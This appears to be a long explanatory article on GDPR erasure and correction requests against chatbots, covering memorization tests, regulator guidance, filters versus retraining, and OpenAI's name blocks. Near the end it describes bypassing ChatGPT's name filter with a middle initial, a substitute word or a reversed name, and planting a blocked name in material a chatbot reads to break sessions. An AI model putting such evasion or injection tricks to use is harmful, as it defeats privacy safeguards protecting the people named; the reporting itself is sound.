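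Staufer's dataset, WikiMem, contains more than 5,000 sentence templates for 243 kinds of fact about people, from occupation to criminal convictions, taken from the public database Wikidata. For each kind, it also has 100 values that belong to other people. To test whether a model has memorized that Jane Doe is a biologist, the method puts "biologist" into a sentence about her, then replaces it with each alternative, such as "nurse" or "carpenter".

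For each sentence, the method computes the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the same sum of −log p over the words that training lowers. A sentence that the model finds more probable has a lower NLL. Comparing these numbers directly would favor common occupations and guesses based on how a name looks. A model might give "Danish" a high probability as Jens Jensen's nationality without having memorized anything about him. Staufer therefore scores a value v for a person named h as

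s(h, v) = [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h, v)] − α × average of [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h̃, v)]

Here h₀ is a generic subject such as "This person", and h̃ stands for scrambled versions of the name, such as "Jane Eod" for Jane Doe. The first bracket measures how much more probable the real name makes the sentence than the generic subject does. The second measures the same effect for the scrambled names, and the method subtracts it.

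Staufer sets α to 1, so the two NLL(h₀, v) terms cancel. The score is the average NLL with the scrambled names minus the NLL with the real name. Suppose the sentence with "biologist" has an NLL of 21 for Jane Doe and an average of 24 for the scrambled names, and the sentence with "carpenter" has 19 for Jane Doe and an average of 19.5 for the scrambled names. "Carpenter" is more probable with both the real and the scrambled names, but "biologist" gets the higher score, 3 against 0.5, because the real name lowers its NLL more.

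If the true value scores highest, Staufer treats the fact as memorized. For those facts he also computes a strength, which is how far the true value scores above the highest-scoring false one, relative to the typical gap between a value and its closest alternative.

Staufer tested 15 openly available models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Pythia and Qwen3 families, with 410 million to 70 billion parameters. The subjects were 200 people from Wikidata, half with a high web presence and half with a low one, judged by Wikipedia page views, article length and number of language editions. The facts tested were occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship, each phrased 11 ways.

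All the models memorized substantially more about the well-known people than about the lesser-known ones. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the rates were 38.8% and 22.4%. Model size had a less regular effect, as the results for the lesser-known group show.

| Model (parameters) | Mean memorization rate | People with no memorized facts, out of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pythia (410 million) | 4.4% | 31 |
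| Pythia (6.9 billion) | 11.7% | 7 |
| Pythia (12 billion) | 9.5% | 17 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 11.7% | 12 |
| Qwen3 (30 billion) | 18.3% | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 22.4% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 18.7% | 5 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 13.5% | 23 |
| Mistral Small (24 billion) | 6.9% | 46 |

Staufer says his results show that memorization increases with model size, but in three of the four families the largest model had a lower rate than a smaller one. He suspects that Mistral's developers filtered or deduplicated the 24-billion-parameter model's training data. Strength rose more steadily, from 2.73 in the smallest Pythia to 3.77 in the largest Llama, so he suggests that larger models hold facts with more certainty but don't necessarily memorize more of them. He did not test commercial chatbots.

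The rates depend heavily on how many phrasings have to succeed. Staufer says he counted a fact only if all 11 did, though he also describes the rate as the percentage of phrasings that succeeded, which is a looser measure. When he counted a fact if any one phrasing succeeded, the rate for well-known people in the smaller Llama rose above 80%. He thinks this lenient count may be enough legally, because the GDPR concerns data that people can retrieve by reasonably likely means. It also suits requesters, since a single successful question can harm them. But it lets in more lucky guesses. If the model ranked 101 values at random in each of 11 independent attempts, the true value would come first at least once about 10% of the time.

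### Private people with common names

Even the lesser-known people in Staufer's experiment have Wikidata entries. The bookkeeper has none, so these rates are weak evidence of how likely a model is to have memorized his bankruptcy.

His name causes a further problem, because WikiMem identifies people by name alone. If "planning director" gets the top score for "Jens Jensen", the model has linked that occupation with the name, which is correct for one man and wrong for the other two. And if "teacher" is among the 100 alternatives, the model could score it above "bookkeeper" because of the chemistry teacher's web pages. The test would then suggest that the model hadn't memorized the bookkeeper's occupation, when it had only memorized more about his namesake. Scrambled names don't solve this, because they correct for how a name looks, not for other people who share it.

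Adding details such as "bookkeeper" and "Aarhus" to the sentence should help separate the men. Staufer tried putting up to four other facts about the person first, and this consistently lowered the rate and strength of memorization. He assumes that the extra context made more continuations plausible, so the true one received a smaller share of the probability. Earlier research he cites, however, found that such details made personal data easier to extract. A low score for "Jens Jensen, the bookkeeper in Aarhus" could therefore mean that the model has not memorized the fact, or only that the longer sentence lowered the score.

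WikiMem also tests only facts that somebody supplies. It could test the bankruptcy, because the bookkeeper mentioned it, but it could test the fraud conviction only if staff had already seen it in an answer.

To check for conflation, the company could adapt the method by describing each of the three men in turn and comparing the probability the model gives to "filed for bankruptcy in 2009" after each description. If the probability is high for the bookkeeper and low for the others, the model probably distinguishes them on this point. If it is similar for all three, the model may have tied the bankruptcy to the name, or it may give bankruptcy a similar probability for anyone. Running the same descriptions with a different common name, such as Peter Hansen, would help distinguish these explanations.

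## When a request must be granted and which remedies regulators accept

The company now knows that its chatbot can mention the bankruptcy by drawing on either the newspaper's website or the model's weights. It has to decide whether the bookkeeper is entitled to have that stopped and, if so, how much it must do to stop it. It should decide these separately, because a company that finds the remedy expensive will be tempted to conclude that the request was weak.

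### Grounds and exceptions in the GDPR

Article 16 of the GDPR entitles people to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. Article 21 lets them object, on grounds relating to their particular situation, to processing that a controller justifies by its "legitimate interests". This legal basis covers processing that a controller needs for a lawful aim, as long as the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh that aim. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), private companies often rely on it when they scrape the web for training data, since they could hardly obtain consent from everyone whose data they collect. Once someone objects, the controller must stop processing that person's data unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override the person's interests.

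Article 17 contains the right to erasure itself, with six grounds.

| Ground in Article 17(1) | How it could arise with a chatbot |
|---|---|
| The controller no longer needs the data for its purpose | The company has finished training but still stores the 2009 article |
| The person withdraws consent, and no other legal basis applies | A user had agreed to let the company train on his conversations |
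| The person objects, and no overriding grounds exist | The bookkeeper objects to answers about his bankruptcy |
| The processing was unlawful | The company scraped someone's medical history without a valid exemption |
| EU or national law requires erasure | A statute requires the company to delete a record after a fixed period |
| The controller collected the data while offering an online service to a child | A user who signed up at twelve wants her old chats deleted |

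Most requests about scraped text will rely on the objection ground. CNIL describes the right to erasure as essentially a result of the right to object, so the company usually has to weigh competing interests.

Under Article 17(3), the right to erasure does not apply to the extent that the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archiving or research, or legal claims. For a chatbot, the first exception matters most, and it mainly protects the freedom of users seeking information. Because the exceptions apply only "to the extent" that processing is necessary, the company may have to keep one fact about a person available and suppress another, so it should decide on each statement separately.

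False statements need much less weighing, because the public gains little from reading them. If the company finds no source for the bookkeeper's supposed fraud conviction, it should stop the chatbot from making that claim, whatever it decides about the bankruptcy.

### Weighing privacy against the public's interest

OpenAI publishes the factors it may consider when it reviews a request, including whether the person has a public or professional role and whether the information relates to that role. It may also consider how old, accurate and sensitive the information is, whether it comes from an official source, how it affects the person, and whether it serves public debate or helps users judge someone's professional conduct. Criminal convictions and information about children are listed separately. No single factor is decisive, and one strong factor can outweigh several others.

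These factors closely resemble those courts apply to search engines. In *GC and Others* (2019), the CJEU considered four people who wanted Google to delist pages about them, and whose complaints CNIL had closed. Some of the pages reported an earlier stage of criminal proceedings and were out of date. The judges told search engines to consider how serious the offence was, how the case ended, how much time had passed, the person's role in public life and past conduct, the public's interest at the time of the request, and the consequences for the person. Even if the links stay, the search engine must arrange the results so that they reflect the current legal position. A chatbot's operator could do something similar by ensuring that any answer about a charge also mentions any later acquittal.

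OpenAI's approach to accuracy is less satisfactory because the company relies on the information the requester supplies and says it cannot independently investigate disputed facts. A requester who was cleared in court can send the decision, but someone who was never charged has no such document. The planning director, whom the chatbot sometimes describes as bankrupt, would have to prove that he is not the man in the article. The GDPR requires the controller to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, and comparing a few articles to see which Jens Jensen they concern is a reasonable step.

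On balance, OpenAI should grant the bookkeeper's request, though the case is close. He has settled his debts, and his personal bankruptcy in 2009 still affects what clients think of him. After 17 years, it is weak evidence of how well he does his work. But he keeps other people's accounts, and OpenAI gives weight to information that helps users assess professional services. A small firm might well want to know that its bookkeeper once went bankrupt. OpenAI would have good reason to refuse if the bankruptcy were three years old or if he had lost clients' money.

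### Two people named Anne Nielsen

Two invented women named Anne Nielsen each ask a company to stop its chatbot from mentioning true events from their past. The first works in a warehouse in Aalborg. In 2006, when she was 22, a court gave her a suspended sentence for handling stolen goods, and a local newspaper printed her name. The second is a mayor. In 2023 she voted to sell municipal land to a business partly owned by her brother, and the auditors criticized her for it.

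The warehouse worker should succeed. She has no public role, the offence was minor, 20 years have passed, and an employer who reads about it may turn her down. Article 10 of the GDPR also gives data about criminal convictions special protection. But an old conviction does not guarantee success. In *NT1 and NT2 v Google* (2018), two businessmen asked the High Court in London to make Google delist reports of their "spent" convictions, for which English law treated them as rehabilitated. The judge ruled for NT2, who had shown remorse and whose past offence had little bearing on his current business, but against NT1, whose offence involved dishonesty in business. NT1 had shown no remorse and was still in business, so the judge thought the information could still help people who dealt with him.

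The mayor's request should fail because the vote was a recent official act that voters may want to take into account. She would still have a strong case if the chatbot gave out her home address or described an illness that had no bearing on her work. The warehouse worker's success may not be permanent, since the public would have more interest in her past if she stood for the town council.

Both requesters are named Anne Nielsen. If the company grants the warehouse worker's request by blocking the name, it also hides the mayor's land sale, which it has just refused to do. An employee who searches for the name could also find political coverage of the mayor, mistake the warehouse worker for a public figure and wrongly refuse her request.

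### Whether the model itself contains personal data

The company can stop the chatbot from mentioning the bankruptcy without changing the model's weights. Whether the bookkeeper can demand more depends partly on whether the weights contain personal data, and European regulators have disagreed about this.

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), concludes that language models do not store personal data. Models split text into tokens, so "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the paper argues that training captures only how such fragments relate to one another. The CJEU has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they serve to single out a person or a person's property. According to the paper, a fragment such as "ller" has no such function, and the learned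 relations between fragments are too abstract to relate to any individual.

HmbBfDI also discounts experiments in which researchers extracted training data from models. A plausible statement about a person may match the training data by coincidence, and an outsider can usually confirm a match only with access to that data. Extraction typically takes a deliberate attack, which requires skill and money and may be illegal in Germany. Under CJEU case law, information counts as personal only if someone can identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort.

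The argument about fragments would also wrongly imply that a bankruptcy register does not relate to anybody, because its individual letters do not. The important question is whether people can get the facts back out, and they often can without attacking the model, by asking a chatbot who somebody is.

The EDPB (2024) took this view in Opinion 28/2024, five months after the Hamburg paper. It reasoned that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal them, and that users may obtain them by accident. Regulators should therefore decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. The developer must show that nobody using reasonable means could extract personal data related to the training data, and that the model's outputs do not relate to the people whose data went into it. A model designed to answer questions about specific people using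 personal data from its training cannot be anonymous.

Few general chatbots could pass that test. CNIL says that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, especially about public figures. BfDI (2025), Germany's federal authority, says such models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The Hamburg paper's view now looks like a minority position, though the CJEU had not ruled on the question when Hamburg wrote the paper.

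Even under Hamburg's reading, the bookkeeper could demand that the answers stop. HmbBfDI accepts that when a chatbot gives wrong information about someone, that person can demand access, correction and, where applicable, erasure with respect to the system's input and output. The bookkeeper could not demand a change to the weights, however. If the company later searched its own systems and found the bankruptcy only in the weights, it would owe him nothing until the chatbot mentioned the bankruptcy.

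### Can a requester insist on retraining?

The surest way to remove the 2009 article's influence is to delete the article from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. CNIL calls retraining the most effective remedy but accepts that a controller may refuse it if it would be disproportionate. CNIL weighs how sensitive the data are and how much harm their disclosure could do against the controller's freedom to conduct a business. That second consideration includes the computing power, money and staff that retraining would take, and its environmental impact.

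CNIL gives two examples. In the first, a public figure asks the developer of a large language model to erase information about him, although the model correctly informs users about his public functions. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining would be very expensive. In the second, a model trained on real cases for insurers reveals the financial settlement of one person's claim, and the developer must in principle propose a solution.

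The first example is weaker support for refusing requests because of cost than it seems. The public figure wanted to remove accurate information about his public role, so his request would probably have failed even if retraining were free. CNIL gives no example of a private person with a strong case losing only because of cost.

Some legal scholars reject the cost argument altogether. Juliussen and colleagues, quoted by Grasshoff and colleagues, argue that full retraining is the only method with a theoretically proven guarantee, and that a request for it therefore has a legal basis in Article 17. The article's wording gives them some support. Its first paragraph obliges the controller to erase personal data and does not mention cost. Cost appears only in the second paragraph, which covers informing other controllers.

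CNIL's position works best for requests based on an objection, because Article 21 already requires a balancing of interests, in which the controller can include its costs. It works less well if the company had no right to process the data. Apart from its exceptions, Article 17 has no balancing test for unlawful processing, and a company should not find it easier to resist erasure because it spent more on breaking the law. Even so, a regulator is unlikely to order a new training run to remove one bankruptcy if another measure reliably keeps it out of the answers.

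Under CNIL's guidance, developers can collect requests and carry them out together at the next periodic retraining, using filters in the meantime if waiting would miss the GDPR's deadline for responding. They must also keep up with advances in the technology, because they could later have to grant a request that they may refuse today. Even if the company only filters the current model, it should therefore keep a record of the bookkeeper's request and leave the article out of the next model's training data.

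### Filters as an accepted remedy

If retraining is disproportionate, CNIL recommends filtering the system's outputs, provided the controller shows that the filter works and that users cannot get around it. It prefers general rules that stop the system from producing personal data, rather than a "blacklist" of people who have made requests. For example, software could recognize names and replace them with pseudonyms wherever the system has no need to produce personal data.

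Replacing every recognized name suits a program that summarizes insurance claims better than a general chatbot, which could then not tell users who the planning director is. The chatbot's operator will usually need the fallback that CNIL allows, a filter based on a list of requesters. CNIL wants the operator to keep that list secure and assess how the filter changes the outputs. It warns that an attacker could work out from those changes who has objected.

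The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 similarly includes output filters and techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data after training among the measures that can reduce a model's impact on people. It also suggests that developers let people report memorized data, with a way to reproduce it, so that the developers can assess whether unlearning would help. These are examples of safeguards that may help a company justify its processing, but the EDPB does not require any of them.

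The draft *Guidelines 03/2026*, which the EDPB adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026, are more specific. They acknowledge that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model with current technology. If a model outputs such data, the controller should immediately stop it from doing so, for instance by strengthening output filters or restricting certain prompts or functions. In the longer term, the controller should consider unlearning, which may replace filters or retraining if it becomes able to guarantee that specific data are gone.

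That passage covers only special categories of data that a developer scraped unintentionally. These categories include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, but not bankruptcy. Still, it would be strange for a regulator to accept a filter for someone's medical history but demand retraining for the bookkeeper's old debts, so the draft probably indicates what the EDPB would accept for him too.

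### The comparison with search engines

The GDPR generally prohibits processing special categories of data without an exemption, but a search engine that indexes the whole web cannot avoid processing them. In *GC and Others*, the CJEU therefore applied the prohibition to search engines only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means they check a page when someone asks. The EDPB's draft extends this reasoning to developers who scrape such data incidentally, if their activity is similar enough to a search engine's and they take measures to keep the data from spreading.

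Privacy World, a blog by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, argues that the comparison fails. It says the court could be flexible with search engines because they can always undo the harm to an individual by delisting the page, and anyone can check that the page is gone from the results. A model's developer, it argues, cannot remove one person from the weights and can only hide what the model has learned. Privacy World also rejects the claim that filters reduce the interference with people's rights, since the data remain in the model. Grasshoff and colleagues share part of this concern. They note that users have found ways around such filters, and doubt that filters can be more than an emergency measure for cases where every other remedy is disproportionate.

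Delisting keeps a page out of the search results for a person's name without erasing anything, which makes it a kind of output filter. If European law has accepted that remedy since 2014, leaving data in the weights cannot by itself make a chatbot's filter inadequate.

A better objection is that precision is harder for a chatbot than for a search engine. To delist a page, a search engine withholds one web address, so it doesn't have to work out which John Smith the searcher means, and the requester can verify the result in seconds. A chatbot's filter has to recognize a fact in many different wordings and determine whom each sentence is about. If one John Smith is a bookkeeper who went bankrupt and another is a teacher, the filter can miss the bankruptcy in one answer and delete a sentence about the teacher in the next. The company can therefore rely on the comparison with search engines only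 to the extent that its filter is nearly as accurate as delisting.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a complaint by a person in the Netherlands who asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data it had used for training, and later objected to such use. OpenAI replied that it has no index of the people in its training data. It said it could search for a specific verified identifier, such as an email address, but that this would not find every mention of a person. It found no instance of the complainant's email address, and promised to filter the person's verified personal data out of future training runs. The complainant did not respond further, so the regulator treated the complaint as withdrawn and closed it in 2025.

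This was a settlement, so it does not establish that the offer satisfied the law. But it suggests a limit to what OpenAI can promise someone like the bookkeeper. Filtering an email address out of the training data affects one person, but if OpenAI filtered "Jens Jensen" as verified personal data, future models would learn less about every man with that name.

### The complaints about a birth date and a murder

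Two complaints by noyb, a privacy organization in Vienna, test what happens when a chatbot is wrong about someone. noyb filed the first in Austria in April 2024 for an unnamed public figure, who Fortune (2024) reported was noyb's founder, Max Schrems. ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for him, and he asked OpenAI to stop this. According to the complaint, OpenAI told him that it couldn't. It said it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that this would block all information about him.

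That left Schrems a choice between a wrong birthday and no answers about him at all. A date of birth is a single, checkable fact, so the reply implied that OpenAI could not correct other facts about people either. It also shows how a name block can come about without anyone asking for one, since OpenAI said it had no other tool.

The complaint has moved slowly. According to noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority attempted a settlement in May 2024 and decided in September that it did not have sole responsibility for the case. Mondaq explains that Ireland's Data Protection Commission had been OpenAI's lead EU regulator since February 2024 because OpenAI has an Irish subsidiary. The commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. In late 2025, noyb's page still listed the complaint as pending and showed no later steps.

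The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed with the Norwegian authority on 20 March, quotes the answer he received when he asked who he was. According to the answer, he had killed two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill the third, and received a 21-year sentence. Holmen has never been accused of a crime, but he does have three sons and come from Trondheim, where the murders supposedly took place. noyb describes the age gap in the story as eerily similar to the real one.

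OpenAI answered his complaint with what noyb calls a template response. By the time noyb filed its own complaint, ChatGPT had gained web search, and noyb accepted that this might make the story less likely to recur, but the old conversation still existed. noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples) until it gave accurate results about him. It also asked for a temporary restriction on processing his data during the investigation and suggested a fine.

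Holmen therefore wants a different remedy than the bookkeeper does. Blocking his name would stop the model from repeating the murder story, but it would not make the model accurate about him. The block would probably affect few other people, since hardly anyone else is likely to have the same three names.

noyb had hoped to keep this case in Norway, arguing that OpenAI's Irish office made no real decisions about the model. The Irish commission is now the lead authority anyway. noyb lists the case as still pending 20 months after filing, and its last recorded update dates from June 2025. Neither complaint has produced a published decision on whether a filter, a name block or further training is enough.

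### Are invented statements personal data?

OpenAI could argue that the GDPR does not cover the murder story because it contains no information about Holmen, only a fiction with his name in it. Jansen takes this question seriously in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, published in October 2026. For him, the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. If a user asks for a crime story with Holmen as the villain, a reader knows not to believe it. The response Holmen got included a date, a place and a prison sentence, and read like a news summary.

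This distinction seems right and fits what regulators have written. The EDPB's opinion refers to extracting "accurate or inaccurate" personal data from a model, where the inaccurate data results from statistical inference. The EDPB's draft guidelines apply the accuracy principle to a model's outputs as well as its training data. CNIL mentions a false attribution of criminal conduct as a reason someone might object. Even the Hamburg paper, which denies that models store personal data, gives people rights over wrong answers about them. If false statements fell outside the GDPR, its right to correct inaccurate data would have little effect.

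A common name makes it harder to decide whether a request must be granted, because data are personal only if they relate to someone identifiable. "Arve Hjalmar Holmen" and Trondheim together identify one man, but "Jens Jensen was convicted of fraud" could refer to any of thousands. If the chatbot generates that sentence in answer to a question about the bookkeeper in Aarhus, the context identifies him, and he can demand that the company stop it. If the user typed only the name, it is uncertain whether the sentence relates to him, to another Jensen or to nobody. The company should therefore save the question along with the answer, and should read an ambiguous sentence as a user would. For example, a client who had just hired the bookkeeper would assume that the sentence referred to him.

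### Pending EU changes and rules elsewhere

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. One provision would require developers who find special categories of data in a training set or model to remove that data. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would instead have to prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. This would write into law roughly the approach that CNIL and the EDPB have taken in guidance.

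The proposal was still under negotiation in September 2026, when noyb's *EU Member States plan “digital expropriation” of Europeans* reported on a leaked document from Ireland, which then chaired the member states' talks. By noyb's account, the document would let AI companies' interests take precedence over people's fundamental rights. noyb campaigns against the change and is a party to both complaints above, so its summary is not neutral. But if the final law gives companies' interests more weight, objections such as the bookkeeper's would be harder to win.

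Outside the EU, the bookkeeper's chances would vary a good deal. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's articles on correction, erasure and objection in its own version of the law, so the grounds for a request are much the same there, but the EDPB's guidance does not bind British regulators.

California law would probably not help him. Since 2025, the state's privacy act has defined personal information to include information held in AI systems that can output it, which settles the Hamburg question by statute. But the right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the consumer, and the act excludes much publicly available information, including what the business reasonably believes to come from widely distributed media. A scraped newspaper article is excluded on both grounds. He might have a better case over the invented fraud conviction, because the act also gives consumers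 a right to correct inaccurate information, and no newspaper published that story.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act lets people who have obtained access to their data demand its correction or deletion, unless another statute requires the organization to collect it. They can also demand that the organization suspend processing, a term that fits a filter better than "deletion" does. Because access comes first, requesters depend heavily on how thoroughly the company searches the model for their data.

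Brazil's data protection law lets people have unnecessary, excessive or unlawfully processed data anonymized, blocked or deleted, but in 2021 the country's Supreme Federal Court rejected a general right to be forgotten. The family of Aída Curi, a young woman murdered in 1958, had sued a television network for re-enacting the crime decades later. The court held that the passage of time alone cannot justify suppressing true facts that the media obtained lawfully, and it left judges to assess abuses case by case. The bookkeeper's best argument in Europe, that the 2009 bankruptcy is old, would carry much less weight in Brazil.

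### What regulators say about namesakes

Neither CNIL's guidance nor the EDPB's draft guidelines discuss the harm that a remedy can do to a namesake. CNIL's guidance mentions people who share a name only as a difficulty in identifying the requester. The EDPB's draft guidelines recommend filters and restrictions on prompts without considering that a restricted prompt may contain someone else's name. CNIL comes closest when it advises assessing how a filter affects outputs. A careful company could include namesakes in that assessment, but CNIL does not ask for it.

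The GDPR protects namesakes unevenly. The planning director can invoke the accuracy principle if a remedy leads the chatbot to describe him as the bankrupt, but he has no obvious claim if the chatbot stops mentioning him, because the GDPR does not give anyone a right to appear in a chatbot's answers. People who wanted to read about his building permits also lose that information, and they are even less likely than he is to complain to a data protection authority.

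The company nevertheless has good legal reasons to keep its remedy narrow. Article 17 entitles the requester to have data "concerning him or her" erased, which does not include the teacher's school page or the director's press coverage. Freedom of information limits the right even for the requester's own data, and it weighs fully in favor of keeping lawful information about other people available. A company that blocks the name "Jens Jensen" therefore cannot say that the bookkeeper's request required it to. It can say at most that it had no more precise tool, and that excuse weakens as better tools become available.

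## Blocking a name in the output

The quickest way to keep the bookkeeper's bankruptcy out of a chatbot's answers is to stop every answer that contains the words "Jens Jensen". This form of output suppression is called a name block, and it matches a string of characters regardless of whom the text is about. OpenAI began blocking names in ChatGPT in early 2023, and at least one of those blocks was still in place two years later.

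### How the filter works

The model writes its answer as usual. A separate program compares the text with a list of names and, if it finds one, ends the answer and shows an error message. The model's weights do not change, so the model can still mention the bankruptcy wherever that program isn't running.

Chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the operator has to choose whether to check for a blocked name before or after the text reaches the screen. "Jens Jensen" is 11 characters long, including the space, so a program that always holds back the latest 10 characters can stop the answer before any of the name appears. Checking the text after it is displayed avoids this delay but may show users part of the name.

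ChatGPT seems to have used the second method. The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, whose name was on the list, described its behavior in a December 2024 article for *The Atlantic*, reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space*. ChatGPT stopped either just before his name or a couple of syllables into it. It carried on normally if the name included his middle initial, or if he told it to write "banana" instead. Zittrain concluded that the filter was separate from the model and acted on its output. A test in 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* supports this. ChatGPT also stopped when asked to read "reyam divad" from right to left, although the prompt contained the name only backwards.

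Checking the output can catch a name that doesn't appear in the user's question. If someone asks which bookkeepers in Aarhus have gone bankrupt, the filter stops the answer when it reaches Jensen's name. But the filter misses answers that leave the name out, such as "Yes, in 2009" when someone asks whether the owner of a certain Aarhus firm ever went bankrupt.

### Which spellings to match

The operator also has to decide how closely the text must match the listed name. Every rule in the table blocks the teacher and the planning director along with the bookkeeper. The last column shows who else each rule affects.

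| What the filter matches | What it still misses | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| "Jens Jensen" as whole words | "Jens Jensens" (the Danish possessive), "Jensen, Jens", "Jens Peter Jensen", "J. Jensen" | Nobody |
| "Jens Jensen" inside longer words too | "Jensen, Jens", "Jens Peter Jensen", "J. Jensen" | Anyone named Jens Jensenius |
| "Jens" and "Jensen" with a middle name or initial between them | "Jensen, Jens", "J. Jensen" | Men who use a middle name to set themselves apart |
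| "J. Jensen" | "Jens from Aarhus" | Jørgen, Jette and Jakob Jensen |
| Anything one letter away from "Jens Jensen" | "Jens Peter Jensen", "J. Jensen" | Jens Jessen, Jens Jepsen and Jes Jensen |
| "Jensen" alone | Answers that give only his first name or job | Everyone with the surname |

A filter for Latin letters does not catch the bookkeeper's name in a Russian text, which would spell it Йенс Йенсен. English texts spell the same Arabic name Mohammed, Muhammad or Mohamed, so the operator must list every spelling to protect one man, and each spelling affects more namesakes.

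A trained detector can make similar mistakes. The *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), which documents a model for finding and redacting personal data, reports that the model may miss initials, uncommon names and names that follow regional conventions, and may redact public entities when the context is ambiguous.

CNIL's condition is that users cannot get around the filter, so one they can bypass with a middle initial does not meet it. Loosening the match to fix this would affect more people who never requested erasure.

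### The names that stopped ChatGPT

The first known block concerned Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. In early 2023 he threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed misconduct at a company. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), the dispute ended that April when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. About a month after Hood's threat, a reader of the technology blog Techdirt noticed that ChatGPT failed when it reached Hood's name. The filter therefore also prevented ChatGPT from telling anyone that Hood was the whistleblower.

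OpenAI offered the same remedy to people who had asked for something else. The privacy advocate Alexander Hanff requested erasure in April 2023 after finding that ChatGPT was telling people he was dead. According to *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Edwards and Binns, 2024), he reported that OpenAI had put a filter on his name. He considered this inadequate and demanded that the company delete its GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, which it does not seem to have done. The privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik wanted to know what data OpenAI held about him and how it had obtained them. By his account, the company at one point tried to comply by blocking the generation of data about him.

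Few people noticed the blocks until late November 2024, when Reddit users discovered that ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". Within days, users and journalists found five more blocked names.

| Name | Who he is | Why OpenAI may have blocked the name |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | He threatened to sue over the bribery story |
| Jonathan Turley | Law professor at George Washington University | ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment allegation against him |
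| Jonathan Zittrain | Law professor at Harvard | OpenAI found fabrications in a spot check |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection regulator | He publicized an erasure request |
| David Faber | Unclear | Unknown |
| David Mayer | Unclear | OpenAI called it a mistake |

Only Zittrain's entry is based on OpenAI's own explanation for blocking him. Ars Technica inferred most of the other reasons from the men's past complaints, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* objected that this was speculation. Complaining did not always lead to a block. Ars Technica found that ChatGPT could still write the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023.

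By 3 December 2024, OpenAI had lifted the block on David Mayer. It told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", but did not identify the tool or say which David Mayer it was supposed to flag, if any. Many users suspected that the block concerned David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family, and 404 Media counted five threads about the name on a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories.

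Techdirt thought another David Mayer, an American theater historian who lived in Britain, was more likely. According to the opening of a *New York Times* report, carried in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 855*, a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used his name, which caused the professor trouble in the last years of his life. There is no evidence that he asked OpenAI for anything, but his case shows that matching people by name caused harm before chatbots existed.

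OpenAI told Zittrain that ChatGPT treated only a tiny number of names this way, because of either privacy requests or persistent hallucinations. He had never complained about how ChatGPT described him. He was apparently one of a few professors whose names the company had spot-checked around 2023, and it added him to the list because of the fabrications it saw. The mechanism was a patch from early 2023 that had stayed largely unchanged. OpenAI said that building something more refined was on its to-do list.

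The blocks covered the ChatGPT apps but not the API, which developers use to build their own products on OpenAI's models. The programmer Willison (2024), in *3rd December 2024*, described the API as entirely unaffected. A false story about Hood could therefore still appear in another company's chatbot running on the same model. An engineer who tested for the block through the API would have found none and might have concluded that OpenAI had done nothing.

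It is unclear which of the six names remain blocked in 2026. The latest dated test of any of them seems to be one that MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, published on 25 April 2025. The group asked ChatGPT who Jonathan Turley was and repeatedly got the old error message.

OpenAI does not seem to have announced a replacement for the filter either. Under its current policy, it offers to stop "certain personal information" from appearing in answers, which suggests a narrower remedy than blocking a whole name. In a separate account of its privacy measures, OpenAI says it trains its models to decline some requests for data about individuals, even if the data are public. It does not explain in either statement how it now tells a requester from a namesake.

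### Who loses when a name is blocked

If a job applicant named David Mayer had pasted his CV into ChatGPT in November 2024, the conversation would have ended with an error message that did not mention his name, so he might have blamed the file. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. If a company blocked "Jens Jensen", the chemistry teacher could not use the chatbot to draft a letter signed with his own name, and residents could not ask it about the planning director's decisions.

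Readers would also lose access to pages that mention the name only in passing. If a report on school funding quoted a Jens Jensen once, a chatbot's summary could break off at the name. Ars Technica expected ChatGPT's web search to have trouble with the magazine's own article about the blocks. Anyone can also cut short another user's session by planting a blocked name in material the chatbot reads.

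Users who see an error message at least know that something is missing. When Zittrain asked who had founded the Berkman Klein Center, ChatGPT named two of his colleagues and left him out, although he was a founder too. It stopped with an error only when he pressed further. A student who accepted the first answer would have had an incomplete list and no reason to doubt it.

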